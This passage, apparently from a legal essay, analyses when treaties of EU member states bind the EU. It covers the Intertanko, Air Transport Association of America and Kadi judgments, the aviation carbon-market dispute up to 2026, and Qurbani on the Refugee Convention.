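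The judges rejected the first step of her argument by refusing any review against the law of the sea convention. Some of the convention's articles, including the one on innocent passage, seem to give rights to ships. The court said that these rights did not pass to the owners, because a ship's legal status depends on its flag state, not its owner. The flag state must also ensure that its ships are safe, and may be liable to other states if it fails. The court set aside the convention's rules on deep seabed mining, which involve private companies, because they were irrelevant to the case.

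Pereira regrets that the court did not ask whether the directive's references to the law of the sea convention allowed review of the directive against that convention, as express references can with WTO rules. He concedes that the articles under challenge contained no such reference. His broader complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the two conventions end up creating obligations for private parties even if they give them no rights. He asks whether shipowners should not therefore have some way to challenge a law presented as implementing the conventions.

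The judges never ruled on whether a treaty that binds the EU can incorporate the standards of one that does not. They came closer in *Commune de Mesquer*, where they considered whether the law of the sea convention's article on liability for pollution bound the EU indirectly to the oil-spill conventions. They thought it did not, because the relevant paragraph only obliges states to cooperate. An article that required the parties to apply a specific outside standard, in a treaty that private parties could rely on, would be a better test of Kokott's method.

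### Arguments over the strict test

The best reason for requiring a full transfer is that it protects the EU's own lawmaking process. If ratification by all the members were enough, their governments could agree a treaty outside the EU institutions, without a vote in the European Parliament, and so place its rules above directives that the Parliament and the Council had adopted. Undoing the treaty could then require the agreement of dozens of outside states.

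A looser test would also be hard to apply. If each new directive bound the EU to the matching part of every treaty its members had signed, nobody could say with confidence which articles of MARPOL bound it at any given time. But EU law tolerates much the same uncertainty under the ERTA principle, by which partial legislation can stop members from making new treaties. The EU takes on their existing treaties only after a complete transfer of powers. This difference is defensible, since a power to negotiate binds nobody until it is used, but it means the EU can gain the power to make treaties in a field before it takes on its members' obligations there.

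The EU's decision to regulate ship pollution can remove a protection that shipowners had under national law. Some national constitutions let a private party rely on a treaty against an ordinary statute. Before the directive, an owner in such a country might have used MARPOL to resist a stricter national pollution law. Once the national law implements the directive, a judge who doubts the directive's validity must refer the question to the Court of Justice, which will not review the directive against MARPOL.

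The members also face a conflict, because they remain answerable to outside states under MARPOL while EU law obliges them to apply the directive. Article 351 did not protect the founding members, who accepted MARPOL long after 1958. Since the members make EU law in the Council, the governments that wanted the directive can fairly be criticized for adopting one that conflicts with their treaties. But Greece, Cyprus and Malta had resisted it, and they faced the same conflict.

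A non-EU state whose ships are affected by the directive has better options than a shipowner. It can hold each member to MARPOL, and it can use the dispute procedures of the law of the sea convention, to which the EU is a party. International Law Observer wrote after the judgment that it was still doubtful whether the directive was compatible with the international rules, and raised the question of whether any state would bring such a claim. In 2009 the EU amended the directive to require members to treat serious discharges as criminal offences, and it kept serious negligence as a ground of liability.

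## The civil aviation convention: why nearly all powers were not enough

*Intertanko* required a full transfer of powers before a treaty its members had joined could bind the EU, but it did not show how strictly the court would interpret "full". Aviation was a better test because by 2011 the EU had laws on airline licensing, aircraft safety, accident insurance and compensation for passengers. US airlines still could not persuade the Court of Justice that the main aviation treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, bound the EU.

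### A fall at Luxembourg airport

An earlier case had already suggested the same conclusion. In December 1998 Irène Bogiatzi fell on the tarmac while boarding a Luxair plane in Luxembourg. Five years later she sued the airline and an association of aviation insurers. The Luxembourg courts rejected her claim because the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which governs airlines' liability on international flights, gives passengers only two years to sue. All fifteen countries then in the EU were parties to the convention, but the EU was not. Luxembourg's Court of Cassation asked the Court of Justice whether the convention was part of EU law, and whether its time limit applied to a flight between two member states.

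In *Bogiatzi v Deutscher Luftpool* (2009) the Court of Justice compared the convention with the three EU regulations in the same field. One compensated passengers whom airlines turned away from overbooked flights, but did not cover delays. Another required airlines to insure themselves against accidents, but did not set the conditions of liability. The third covered death and injury, but not damage to baggage or cargo. The member states had therefore kept some of their powers, so the convention did not bind the EU.

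The third regulation dealt with the kind of harm Bogiatzi had suffered, but the gap over baggage and cargo counted against substitution because the court compared the EU's powers with the whole treaty, not just the part in dispute.

This did not help Bogiatzi, who argued that the regulation on injuries, which sets no time limit, should apply on its own. The court replied that the EU had wanted to raise the convention's low compensation caps and otherwise let the two work together. The convention's two-year time limit was a procedural rule that the EU had not meant to displace, so it still applied. The national judges in Luxembourg had also asked whether an airline could interrupt the two years by acknowledging liability. The court did not answer because the convention was not part of EU law, so courts in different member states could still interpret the limit differently.

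### Carbon allowances for the whole flight

The EU's carbon market limits emissions by issuing a fixed number of allowances. A firm must surrender one for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and can buy more or sell any it does not need. In November 2008 the EU adopted a directive that added aviation to the market from 1 January 2012. The directive covered every flight to or from an airport in a member state and counted emissions over the whole route. If a flight from Chicago to London emitted 300 tonnes, the airline owed 300 allowances, although the plane spent most of the journey over North America and the Atlantic.

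In December 2009, the Air Transport Association of America, a trade body, and American, Continental and United Airlines asked the High Court in London to quash the British measures that put the directive into effect. The High Court referred the question of the directive's validity to the Court of Justice. Thirteen European governments, including those of Iceland and Norway, submitted observations.

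The airlines relied on several articles of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The convention gives each state complete sovereignty over its airspace, forbids charges imposed solely for the right to fly over, enter or leave a country, and exempts fuel already on board an arriving aircraft from customs duties. Every EU member had ratified it, but the EU had not.

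### The powers the members had kept

In *Air Transport Association of America v Secretary of State* (2011), the Court of Justice reviewed the EU's legislation in the field, which it had not done for ship pollution. The EU had created an aviation safety agency, harmonised technical requirements and regulated the operation of certain aeroplanes by reference to an annex of the convention. It had exempted commercial aviation fuel from tax, partly to respect obligations under the convention, and had signed a cooperation memorandum with ICAO on security audits. It had also gained, under the ERTA principle, some exclusive powers to make aviation agreements with non-member states.

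The members still awarded traffic rights (permission for airlines to fly particular routes), set airport charges, and decided which parts of their territory aircraft may not fly over. These powers, which the French and Swedish governments had pointed to, were enough to decide the point. The court gave them as examples, so there may have been others.

Under the court's test, the convention binds the EU only if the members have transferred to it "all the powers previously exercised by the Member States" in the matters the convention covers. This rules out a treaty binding the EU in part, a possibility left open by the phrase "in so far as" from the apple case, which the court had repeated just before. Article 351 could not bind the EU to the convention either, since it only stops the institutions from hindering members that are honouring older treaties and creates no duty owed by the EU to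 outside states.

The court added that the EU had not taken over all the powers "to date", which leaves open a later transfer. A full transfer seems unlikely, because the Chicago Convention lets states close areas to aircraft for military reasons or public safety, and governments will probably want to keep that power. If they keep even one such power, the whole convention does not bind the EU, even though the power has no bearing on carbon emissions. Broader treaties are more likely to include a power that states won't transfer.

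The test is easy to apply, but under it nearly complete powers have no more effect than slight ones. An airline that the EU regulates in detail is in no better position to invoke the convention than it would have been before most of those rules existed.

### Chicago standards through the Open Skies Agreement

The shipowners in *Intertanko* had tried to use one treaty to bring in the standards of another. The airlines had a better opportunity to do so, because the EU's Open Skies Agreement with the United States refers to the Chicago Convention in precise terms. Article 15(3) of the agreement requires the parties to follow the environmental standards that ICAO adopts in annexes to the convention, except where they have "filed differences", meaning notified ICAO that they depart from a standard.

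The court accepted that this obligation was clear enough to use in testing the directive. A treaty that binds the EU can therefore allow a court to test EU law against standards made under a treaty that does not. The airlines failed because they could not identify any ICAO standard that the directive broke. An ICAO resolution set out principles for market-based measures on emissions, but nothing in it indicated that a scheme like the EU's contradicted ICAO standards.

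### Custom as another way in

The airlines also relied on customary international law, which binds the EU whether or not it has joined a treaty on the subject. The court bases this on Article 3(5) of the Treaty on European Union, which commits the EU to strictly observing international law.

It had established the point in *A. Racke GmbH & Co. v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1998). Racke, a German importer, paid reduced duties on wine from Kosovo under a cooperation agreement between the EU and Yugoslavia. When war broke out, the Council suspended the concessions by regulation in November 1991, and German customs demanded the full rate. Racke argued that customary international law lets a party suspend a treaty for a change of circumstances only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed.

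The Commission doubted that a private firm could use customary international law to challenge a regulation. The court held that this law binds the EU institutions and forms part of EU law. Racke could invoke it because the regulation had removed rights the firm held directly under the agreement. But the rules were complex and some of their concepts imprecise, so the judges would ask only whether the Council had made a "manifest error of assessment". They found none, because peace in Yugoslavia had been an essential condition of the agreement and there was no point in encouraging trade with a country that was breaking up.

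In the airlines' case the court accepted three principles as custom:

- Each state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over its airspace.
- No state may validly subject any part of the high seas to its sovereignty.
- Aircraft are free to fly over the high seas.

The court did not accept a fourth principle, that an aircraft over the high seas is subject only to the jurisdiction of the state where it is registered. The British government denied that any such rule existed, and Germany partly agreed. Custom in principle places a ship on the high seas under the law of its flag, but the court found insufficient evidence that the same applies to aircraft. This was probably the principle the airlines needed most. If only the United States could regulate an American plane in mid-Atlantic, counting its emissions there would have been much harder to defend.

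Private parties may rely on the three accepted principles on two conditions. The principle must be able to cast doubt on the EU's competence to adopt the law, and the law must affect the claimant's rights under EU law or impose obligations on the claimant. The airlines met both conditions, although the principles appear to create obligations only between states.

This seems at odds with the 2008 ship pollution ruling, in which the court held that private parties could not use the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to challenge EU legislation. That convention also contains the freedom to fly over the high seas, and the court cited the relevant article as evidence of the custom. An airline can therefore rely on the freedom as customary law but not as a provision of a treaty that the EU has approved.

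In return, the court limits its review to manifest errors, on the ground that custom is less precise than a treaty provision. That reasoning suits *Racke*, where the judges had to decide whether a change was radical. It is less convincing for sovereignty over airspace, since the court said that Article 1 of the Chicago Convention codifies the principle. A better justification is that the rule was hard to apply, because reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a state that counts emissions over another country's territory is exercising power there.

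### Why the directive survived

The court based the EU's authority on the plane's presence at an EU airport, where it is physically in a member state and under that state's full jurisdiction. The scheme applied only to airlines that chose a route beginning or ending in the EU, not to planes that merely crossed the EU or flew over the high seas. On that view, the EU was setting a condition for using its airports, and the distance flown elsewhere was used only to calculate what the airline owed.

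The judges added that the EU may set environmental conditions for commercial activity on its territory, and that pollution reaching its territory may have begun outside it. Their reasoning shows that the EU was not policing foreign airspace, but it is a weaker answer to the airlines' practical complaint, because the cost of a flight to London still rose with every kilometre flown over Canada. The court also set no limit on what a state could demand as a condition of landing.

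Under the Open Skies Agreement, each side's laws on the arrival and departure of aircraft apply to the other side's airlines, and the court treated the carbon scheme as one of those laws. The agreement also exempts fuel from taxes and charges. The airlines had a substantial argument that this exemption applied, since the scheme calculated their emissions from the fuel they burned. The court answered that a tax sets a fixed amount per tonne of fuel in advance, whereas the cost of allowances depended on their market price and on how many an airline had received free, and an airline with allowances to spare could make a profit.

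That distinction is correct for an airline's total bill. But each extra tonne of fuel produces about three tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the airline must cover by buying allowances or using ones it could have sold. For that extra tonne, the scheme works much like a fuel tax with a variable rate. Public authorities also auctioned 15 per cent of the allowances, a fact the court did not think significant.

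Finally, the airlines claimed that the scheme limited traffic and amounted to an airport charge. The court found that the scheme did not cap the number of flights or any airline's emissions, and that it treated European and foreign airlines alike.

The finding that the Chicago Convention did not bind the EU may therefore have mattered less than it seems. The court applied the convention's rule on airspace as customary international law. It tested the directive against the fuel exemption, the rule on arriving and departing aircraft and the ban on discriminatory charges because the Open Skies Agreement contains or refers to versions of them. It never directly examined the convention's ban on charges solely for entering or leaving a country. The judges would probably have rejected an argument based on that ban too, because they had decided that the scheme was neither a tax nor an airport charge.

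### The retreat of 2012

Foreign governments did not accept the outcome, and China, India and the United States adopted legislation that they could use to stop their airlines from complying. In *Europe and the ETS*, Owens Thomsen (2026), chief economist of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, calls the dispute among the most contentious in international aviation. In 2012, the first year of the extended scheme, the EU adopted a "stop the clock" decision that limited the carbon market to flights within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

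The EU presented the pause as a way to give ICAO time to agree a worldwide measure. GreenAir News, a specialist publication, also attributes it to international pressure, and both explanations can be true. The EU stopped applying the law to the flights over which the airlines had sued, although its highest court had upheld the law.

The judgment could not have prevented this. It determined how judges in the EU would treat the directive, but other governments had never agreed to let those judges decide the matter. Those governments could still hold each member state to the Chicago Convention, put pressure on European airlines, or withdraw cooperation. Because the court found that the convention did not bind the EU, only the member states were responsible under it for a scheme that EU law required them to run.

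Winning in court still had some value for the EU. The carbon market continued to cover flights within Europe, including those of foreign airlines. The EU suspended the wider scheme only for limited periods, so it could threaten to bring the scheme back. That threat was probably more useful in ICAO than an annulled directive would have been.

In October 2016 ICAO's assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). IATA's *Ten Years on from CORSIA Agreement, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework* (2026) calls on governments to reinforce it. Under CORSIA, airlines compensate for emissions above a baseline by buying and cancelling approved credits from projects elsewhere. The EU's scheme caps the allowances it issues, while CORSIA lets emissions grow as long as airlines pay for offsets. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *EU ETS Reforms*,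 participation in CORSIA is voluntary until the end of 2026, when a mandatory phase with some exemptions begins. GreenAir News reports that China, India and Brazil have not joined so far.

### The dispute in 2026

EU law required the Commission to assess by 1 July 2026 whether CORSIA had become strong enough, and to propose a wider carbon market if it had not. Lecca (2026), in *UN aviation agency urges EU not to expand ETS to international flights*, reported that ICAO had written to the Commission's president in May, asking her not to extend the market to all departing flights.

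The Commission concluded that CORSIA had not been strengthened and that participating countries did not account for the required 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. On 17 July it nevertheless proposed only a partial extension. From 2029 the carbon market would cover flights leaving the European Economic Area for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt, including flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not to the United States, China, India, Brazil or Japan. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the destinations covered as the EU's "immediate neighbourhood". Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA, and a review in 2032 would lead to either a narrower or a wider scheme.

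The Court of Justice's reasoning did not require such caution, since the judges had approved a scheme that covered arriving and departing flights of any distance. The Commission says its design keeps the EU closely aligned with CORSIA while making aviation pay a fair share. The campaign group Transport & Environment notes in *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* that the limit avoids US and Chinese airports and so reduces the risk of retaliation. It estimates that the proposal would cover about 59 per cent of emissions from departing flights. Another group, Opportunity Green, told GreenAir News that including North Africa, which has relatively little traffic with Europe, shows that power matters more than climate in the choice of routes.

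The boundary fits that criticism fairly well, though there is also a commercial reason for it. Airlines based in Istanbul, Dubai and Doha compete with European airlines for long-haul passengers who change planes, and the new scope would raise the cost of flying from Europe to those hubs.

ICAO objected on the day of the proposal, calling the plan a "unilateral expansion" that would be inconsistent with CORSIA's objective and could charge airlines twice for the same emissions. The deduction addresses much of the complaint about double charging, but not the objection that a regional scheme undermines a single worldwide one. The United States said it was "deeply concerned", although its routes are exempt. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes To Extend EU ETS To International Flights Beyond Europe*, a law-firm analysis, predicted that the countries inside the 5,000-kilometre limit would object.

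In Montreal in November 2026, Middle Eastern governments challenged efforts to regulate airlines' emissions outside the existing deal (Lampert, 2026, *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency*). Saudi Arabia and Qatar want CORSIA to be the only climate instrument for aviation, according to the German trade report *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand* (2026).

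In 2011, the airlines could not name any ICAO standard that the carbon market violated. ICAO has since put CORSIA's rules into an annex to the Chicago Convention, so a US airline could now argue that the Open Skies Agreement obliges the EU to follow them. The airline would have to show that those rules prohibit an additional carbon price, which is doubtful, and such a case is less likely to arise because US routes are exempt.

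The exception for filed differences could also matter. ATAG (2026), an aviation industry coalition, reports that a European filing exempts flights within the EU from CORSIA. Only parties to the Chicago Convention can file differences, so the EU depends on its members to file them.

The European Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal, and the EU institutions are aiming for the first quarter of 2027. The pause on long-distance flights runs out on 31 December 2026. Peter Liese, the German member steering the proposal through the Parliament, has said in the past that he opposed extending the market to all departing flights.

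## The UN Charter: Security Council sanctions and the Kadi judgments

Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen by regulation to implement UN sanctions, argued that the freeze violated his fundamental rights. The Council and the Commission replied that the UN Charter left them no choice. Unlike the shipowners and the airlines, they were relying on a treaty to defend an EU law. The EU is not a member of the United Nations, which only states can join, so the courts had to decide whether the Charter bound the EU anyway, and whether a binding Charter would protect the regulation.

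### A list from New York

In October 1999 the UN Security Council ordered all states to freeze the funds of the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. It extended the order to bin Laden and his associates in December 2000. A Sanctions Committee made up of all the Security Council's members decided whom to list. After the Taliban lost power, the Security Council decided in January 2002 to keep the freeze in force against everyone listed, whether or not they had any tie to a government.

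UN members have little room to refuse to carry out Security Council sanctions. Under Article 25 of the Charter they agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 48 they must do so directly and through the international agencies to which they belong. Article 103 gives their duties under the Charter priority over their duties under any other international agreement, including the EU treaties.

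The fifteen countries then in the EU could each have frozen the assets under national law, but they acted through the EU, partly because separate freezes might have distorted competition and the movement of capital. The governments adopted a common foreign-policy position, and the Council of the EU followed it with a regulation whose annex repeated the UN's list. When the Sanctions Committee changed its list, the Commission changed the annex.

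The committee listed Mr Kadi on 17 October 2001, and the Commission added him to the annex two days later. In November they did the same to Al Barakaat, a foundation based in Sweden. Nobody told either of them what the evidence was. Mr Kadi denied any link with terrorism and wrote to the committee. According to his account in *Kadi v Council and Commission* (2005), the first judgment in the case, the committee replied that it did not accept representations from individuals and that complaints about national measures belonged in the courts. He asked the Saudi foreign ministry for help and sued in Luxembourg.

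### Bound by the Charter, and so shielded by it

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, ruled against Kadi on 21 September 2005. It first held that the member states' duties under the Charter prevailed over EU law. Article 103 required this, and Article 351 protected the Charter as an earlier treaty. Five of the six founding members had joined the UN before 1958. West Germany joined only in 1973, but the court traced its commitment to the Charter to agreements made in 1954. It concluded that members "may, and indeed must" disregard any EU rule that kept them from meeting their Charter duties, even a rule of primary law.

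The court held that the Charter did not bind the EU itself towards outside states, because the EU was not a UN member, the Security Council did not address resolutions to it, and it had not succeeded to its members' rights and duties under international law. Within EU law, however, the court held that the Charter did bind the EU. It reached this conclusion by applying the reasoning of the 1972 judgment on apple imports to the members' UN duties and to the powers over sanctions that they had given the EU.

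The court applied substitution generously. Trade policy had passed entirely to the EU before the apple regulations, but the Charter covers the use of force and many other matters over which the members have kept their powers. The EU's powers were limited even over sanctions. The court held that the treaty articles on economic sanctions allowed measures only against countries and against people connected with their rulers. To reach individuals with no such connection, the EU Council also had to rely on a residual clause, which applies when the treaties give the EU an objective but not the necessary powers. The argument would almost certainly have failed under the test the Court of Justice set in *Intertanko* three years later, which requires a full transfer of powers.

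The 2005 court also drew broader duties from the doctrine than the 1972 judgment had. In its view, the EU had to avoid obstructing its members, as Article 351 implies, and also had to adopt every measure within its powers that they needed to fulfil their UN duties.

The regulation was therefore almost immune from challenge. The Security Council had left the EU no discretion over whose assets to freeze, so testing the regulation against EU fundamental rights would in effect mean testing the Security Council's decision. The court held that it had no authority to do that, except to check the decision against *jus cogens*, the small group of international rules from which no state may depart.

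Mr Kadi's case failed under that standard. The freeze was temporary in form, it allowed exemptions for needs such as food, rent and medicine, and he could ask his government to raise his case with the committee. The court accepted that he had "no judicial remedy" for the committee's factual mistakes, and thought the interest in international peace and security outweighed his interest in having one.

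Both sides attacked the exception for *jus cogens*. Mr Kadi argued that it was incoherent for judges to say they could not review resolutions and then review them against one set of rules. Britain, France and the Netherlands made much the same point to get rid of the exception. They added that the rights to property and to a fair hearing cannot belong to *jus cogens*, because the law allows limits on both. That objection is hard to answer, and it means the exception offered a person in Mr Kadi's position very little.

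### The regulation tested against fundamental rights

The Court of Justice overturned the ruling on 3 September 2008, three months after *Intertanko*. IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2008* (2008), a set of course papers from New York University, reproduces the judgment in full.

The court held that, under the EU's founding treaties, the acts of the institutions and member states can be reviewed for compliance with those treaties, and an EU measure is lawful only if it respects fundamental rights. An international agreement cannot alter this. The court agreed with the governments that it could not review a Security Council resolution, even against *jus cogens*. But it held that it could review the EU regulation that implemented the resolution, and that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law.

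The governments and institutions argued mainly that UN law barred the judges from reviewing the regulation. The court answered that the Charter leaves each member free to choose how to implement resolutions under its own legal system, so it does not forbid review by a domestic court. The court was right that states may choose the method, but they may not choose the result. The resolution named the people whose money states had to freeze, so a review that released the money would put the members in breach, whatever the procedure.

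The next argument relied on Article 351. In *Centro-Com* (1997), the court had accepted that the article could justify national measures that departed from the EU's trade policy if a member needed them to carry out UN sanctions. It now held that the article could never justify a departure from the principles at the foundation of EU law, including the protection of fundamental rights and the courts' power to enforce it. UN duties can therefore override some rules of primary law, such as those on trade, but not fundamental rights, a limit the Court of First Instance had not recognised.

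The court then reasoned that if the Charter did bind the EU, with the same rank as agreements that the EU concludes, it would prevail over secondary law but not over primary law or the general principles that include fundamental rights. In support, the court cited its power to block planned agreements that conflict with the founding treaties.

The institutions also pointed to the European Court of Human Rights, which had recently declined to review some measures connected with Security Council resolutions. The Court of Justice replied that those cases concerned conduct attributable to the United Nations, whereas this one concerned an EU regulation.

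Finally, the Commission argued that judges should not intervene as long as the UN gave listed people an acceptable hearing. By 2008 a listed person could send a removal request to a UN contact point. But only governments could comment on the request, the committee did not have to give reasons, and any member could veto a removal. The court did not consider this procedure a substitute for review by a judge.

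The court then applied ordinary EU standards. The Council did not have to warn Mr Kadi before freezing his money, since a warning would have let him move it. But it had to tell him the reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and it never did. Without those reasons, he could not defend himself and the judges could not review the case against him. The regulation therefore breached his right to be heard and his right to effective judicial review. The court thought that freezing the assets of people linked to terrorism was not in itself disproportionate, but it found the restriction on Mr Kadi's property unjustified because he had had no chance to put his case.

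The court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat, but kept the freeze in force for up to three months so that the Council could correct its procedure. The judges accepted that the freeze might still prove justified.

### What happened to Mr Kadi

In October 2008 the Commission sent Mr Kadi a summary of reasons that it had obtained from the Sanctions Committee. He sent back a rebuttal and asked for the evidence. On 28 November, five days before the three-month deadline, the Commission adopted a new regulation that kept his assets frozen. It later told him that the 2008 judgment did not oblige it to disclose the evidence.

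Mr Kadi sued again and won. The General Court of the European Union found that the Commission had observed his rights "only in the most formal and superficial sense", according to its press release *The General Court annuls the regulation freezing Yassin Abdullah Kadi’s funds* (2010). The Commission had refused him even minimal access to the evidence, and had made no real effort to answer him where the allegations were precise enough for him to rebut.

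The Commission, the Council and Britain appealed. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals, against the advice of its advocate general, according to Agence Europe's *Court upholds rejection of appeals against Kadi II ruling* (2013). It was less critical than the General Court of the reasons the EU had given. *Commission v. Kadi*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that the judges found most of the reasons detailed enough for Mr Kadi to defend himself, but that nobody produced information or evidence to support them once he had disputed them. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013), restrictive measures cannot be imposed on him without evidence of his involvement in terrorism.

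The 2013 judgment placed a heavier burden on the EU than the 2008 one. The Commission could previously believe that it only had to pass on the committee's reasons and invite a reply, but now someone had to be able to prove those reasons. The EU does not control the evidence behind a UN listing, so it may depend on whichever government proposed the name. The court's position on immunity was still the same. *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), a post on the sanctions-law blog European Sanctions, reports that the court treated the point as already settled.

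The UN lifted its own restrictions on Mr Kadi in 2012, according to a news report quoted in FDD's *Europe’s Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013). No judgment released his money while the UN still required states to freeze it. In 2008 the court delayed the effect of its judgment by three months, which kept the freeze in place until a new regulation replaced the old one. The General Court annulled the new regulation's restrictions on him in 2010, but the annulment could not take effect during the appeal, which ended after the UN had removed him from its list. The member states therefore never had to choose between the court and the Security Council over Mr Kadi, although he waited almost twelve years for a final ruling.

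### The dispute over autonomy

The 2008 judgment attracted heavy criticism from international lawyers. Andrea Gattini wrote in the *Common Market Law Review* in 2009 that the court had dismissed Article 351 in a cursory way that "verges on the self-righteous", and had swept aside its own precedent in *Centro-Com*. He saw *Kadi* and *Intertanko* as the latest in a series of judgments in which the court reduced the role of international law as far as it could, and with it the members' room for manoeuvre.

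The complaint about *Centro-Com* is weaker than the one about tone. That case was about trade rules, and the court in *Kadi* cited it and did not overrule it. If Article 351 could also override fundamental rights, then any treaty a country had made with non-EU states before joining might do so, even one that had little to do with peace and security.

Gráinne de Búrca, in a 2009 paper on the court and the international legal order after *Kadi*, criticised the judgment as inward-looking. The judges relied on the EU's own principles, although international law also protects the right to a fair hearing. Daniel Halberstam and Eric Stein proposed that the judges should also have tested the regulation against general rules of international law. Courts outside Europe could have used such reasoning, but a judgment based on EU rights gives them little guidance on their own obligations.

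One drawback of that alternative is that judges in Luxembourg would have assessed the Security Council's work by their own reading of international law, and judges elsewhere could have done the same and reached different conclusions. The Court of Justice would also have had to explain why rules from a treaty that does not bind the EU could invalidate an EU law, an argument it had rejected in a ship pollution case three months earlier. Piet Eeckhout, another EU lawyer, suggested that the outcome would not have been very different if the court had taken a more international approach.

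The best defence of the judgment rests on the autonomy of EU law, the doctrine that the EU has its own legal order and decides how outside rules enter it. The Court of Justice laid the basis for this doctrine in judgments of 1963 and 1964, so its approach in 2008 was not new. If only rules that belong to EU law can determine whether an EU measure is valid, a treaty outside EU law can neither invalidate the measure nor protect it from annulment. *Intertanko* and *Kadi* follow the same principle, although the Court left the directive on ship pollution in force and annulled the sanctions regulation.

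Autonomy also has a practical purpose inside the EU. Eckes (2010), in *International law as law of the EU*, considers the court's general principles, which include fundamental rights, crucial in persuading national constitutional courts to accept that EU law prevails over their own. Germany's constitutional court, for example, agreed to let the Court of Justice protect those rights but kept the power to intervene if that protection failed. If the 2005 judgment had stood, a committee of diplomats could have overridden rights that national constitutions guarantee, and national judges would have had reason to check EU laws themselves. This argument does not depend on any particular view of the EU's legal nature.

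Autonomy is harder to defend in the EU's relations with the rest of the world. A sovereign state has the last word on its own constitution, but other states can hold it responsible under international law when that constitution makes it break a treaty. The EU claims a similar last word, but its members bear the responsibility. If the court had released Mr Kadi's money in 2009, outside states would have had a complaint under the Charter against each member but not against the EU.

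As a compromise, the court could treat a treaty of the members as part of EU law whenever an EU measure sets out to implement it. The treaty would rank below primary law, so Mr Kadi could still have relied on his fundamental rights. But the judges would also have had to examine what the Charter required and, in *Intertanko*, to compare the directive with MARPOL. The members would gain because the court could check whether EU institutions had implemented their treaties accurately. The drawback is that governments could then bind the EU legislature to a treaty the EU had never approved, just because the legislature had chosen to implement it. The court rejected this approach in *Intertanko* and had no reason to reconsider it in *Kadi*.

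Both sides of the debate have overstated some points. The abstract of *Joined Cases C-402/05P and C-415/05P*, a comment in the journal *Legal Issues of Economic Integration*, describes the judgment as holding that EU fundamental rights prevail over any international obligation of the EU and its members, including the Charter. That is true only within EU law, because the court expressly left the resolution's primacy in international law untouched. Eckes doubts that the court's record fits on a single scale of friendliness to international law. In 2010 the General Court acknowledged that the criticisms of the 2008 judgment were "not without foundation", but it followed the judgment and left any answer to the Court of Justice. The General Court was hardly neutral, because the 2008 judgment had overturned its own earlier ruling.

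### If the Charter had bound the EU

The Court of Justice never decided whether the Charter binds the EU. It set aside the 2005 judgment because the lower court had refused to conduct a full review. By using the word "supposing", it neither approved nor rejected the use of substitution.

The court could leave open whether the Charter was binding because the answer would not have changed the outcome for Mr Kadi. The sanctions regulation already did what the Security Council wanted, so it would have complied with a binding Charter. Fundamental rights would still have ranked above both the regulation and the Charter.

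The same would be true in the grain silo example. Suppose the regional body this time adopted a regulation to enforce the worldwide ban on the fumigant, and its inspectors closed a silo without telling the owner why or letting him reply. The owner could have the closure annulled for breach of his right to be heard, even if the body had taken over all its members' powers over food storage and was therefore bound by the ban through substitution.

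Substitution therefore matters to a litigant who, like the shipowners, wants to use a treaty to challenge a regulation or directive, but it cannot protect such a law from a challenge based on fundamental rights. Governments that want the EU to carry out a treaty in a way that limits people's rights have to build the necessary safeguards into the EU law, whether or not the treaty binds the EU.

The Charter still had some influence. The court said that the EU must attach special importance to the Security Council's responsibility for peace, and must take due account of a resolution's terms and aims when it drafts measures to carry it out. It delayed the annulment partly because releasing the funds immediately could have irreversibly harmed sanctions that the EU was "required to implement". But it based that requirement on the duty under EU law to act on a common foreign-policy position that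 the members had adopted. The members had brought the Security Council's order into the EU by their own decision, which made it subject to the EU's fundamental rights.

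## The Refugee and Berne Conventions: treaties that EU law itself makes binding

EU law can make a whole treaty binding on the EU, as well as a single Security Council order, and can do so more permanently. The EU has never joined the 1951 Refugee Convention or the Berne Convention on copyright, but its institutions must comply with both, even though the member states have kept some of their powers in those fields. The duty to follow the Refugee Convention comes from the EU's founding treaties, and the duty to follow the Berne Convention comes from two agreements that the EU has joined. How much a private claimant gains from such a duty depends on which EU rule refers to the treaty and how that rule is worded.

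### A command in the founding treaties

The Refugee Convention defines who is a refugee and sets minimum rights for refugees. Article 78(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's asylum policy to be "in accordance with" the convention "and other relevant treaties". Article 18 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees the right to asylum with due respect for the convention.

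These provisions do not make the convention part of EU law for every purpose. Mohammad Qurbani, an Afghan, flew from Greece to Munich in August 2010 on a forged Pakistani passport. Police arrested him at the airport, and he immediately said he wanted asylum. Article 31 of the convention forbids states from punishing refugees for illegal entry if they come directly from danger, report to the authorities without delay and show good cause. A local court acquitted him, partly on that ground. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that he had not come directly, because he had passed through Greece, and that Article 31 did not cover forgery. The appeal court in Bamberg asked the Court of Justice what the article meant.

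In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2014), known as *Qurbani*, the Court of Justice of the European Union declined to interpret Article 31 of the Refugee Convention. The Court can interpret only rules that belong to EU law. A convention the EU has not concluded belongs to EU law only if the EU has taken over all the member states' powers in the field the convention covers. The member states had kept some powers over refugees, including over the subject of Article 31, and Article 78 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union did not change that. The judges would have interpreted Article 31 if an EU law relevant to the case had referred to it. The Commission pointed to a directive that did, but the German court had not mentioned that directive and nothing suggested it was relevant to the prosecution.

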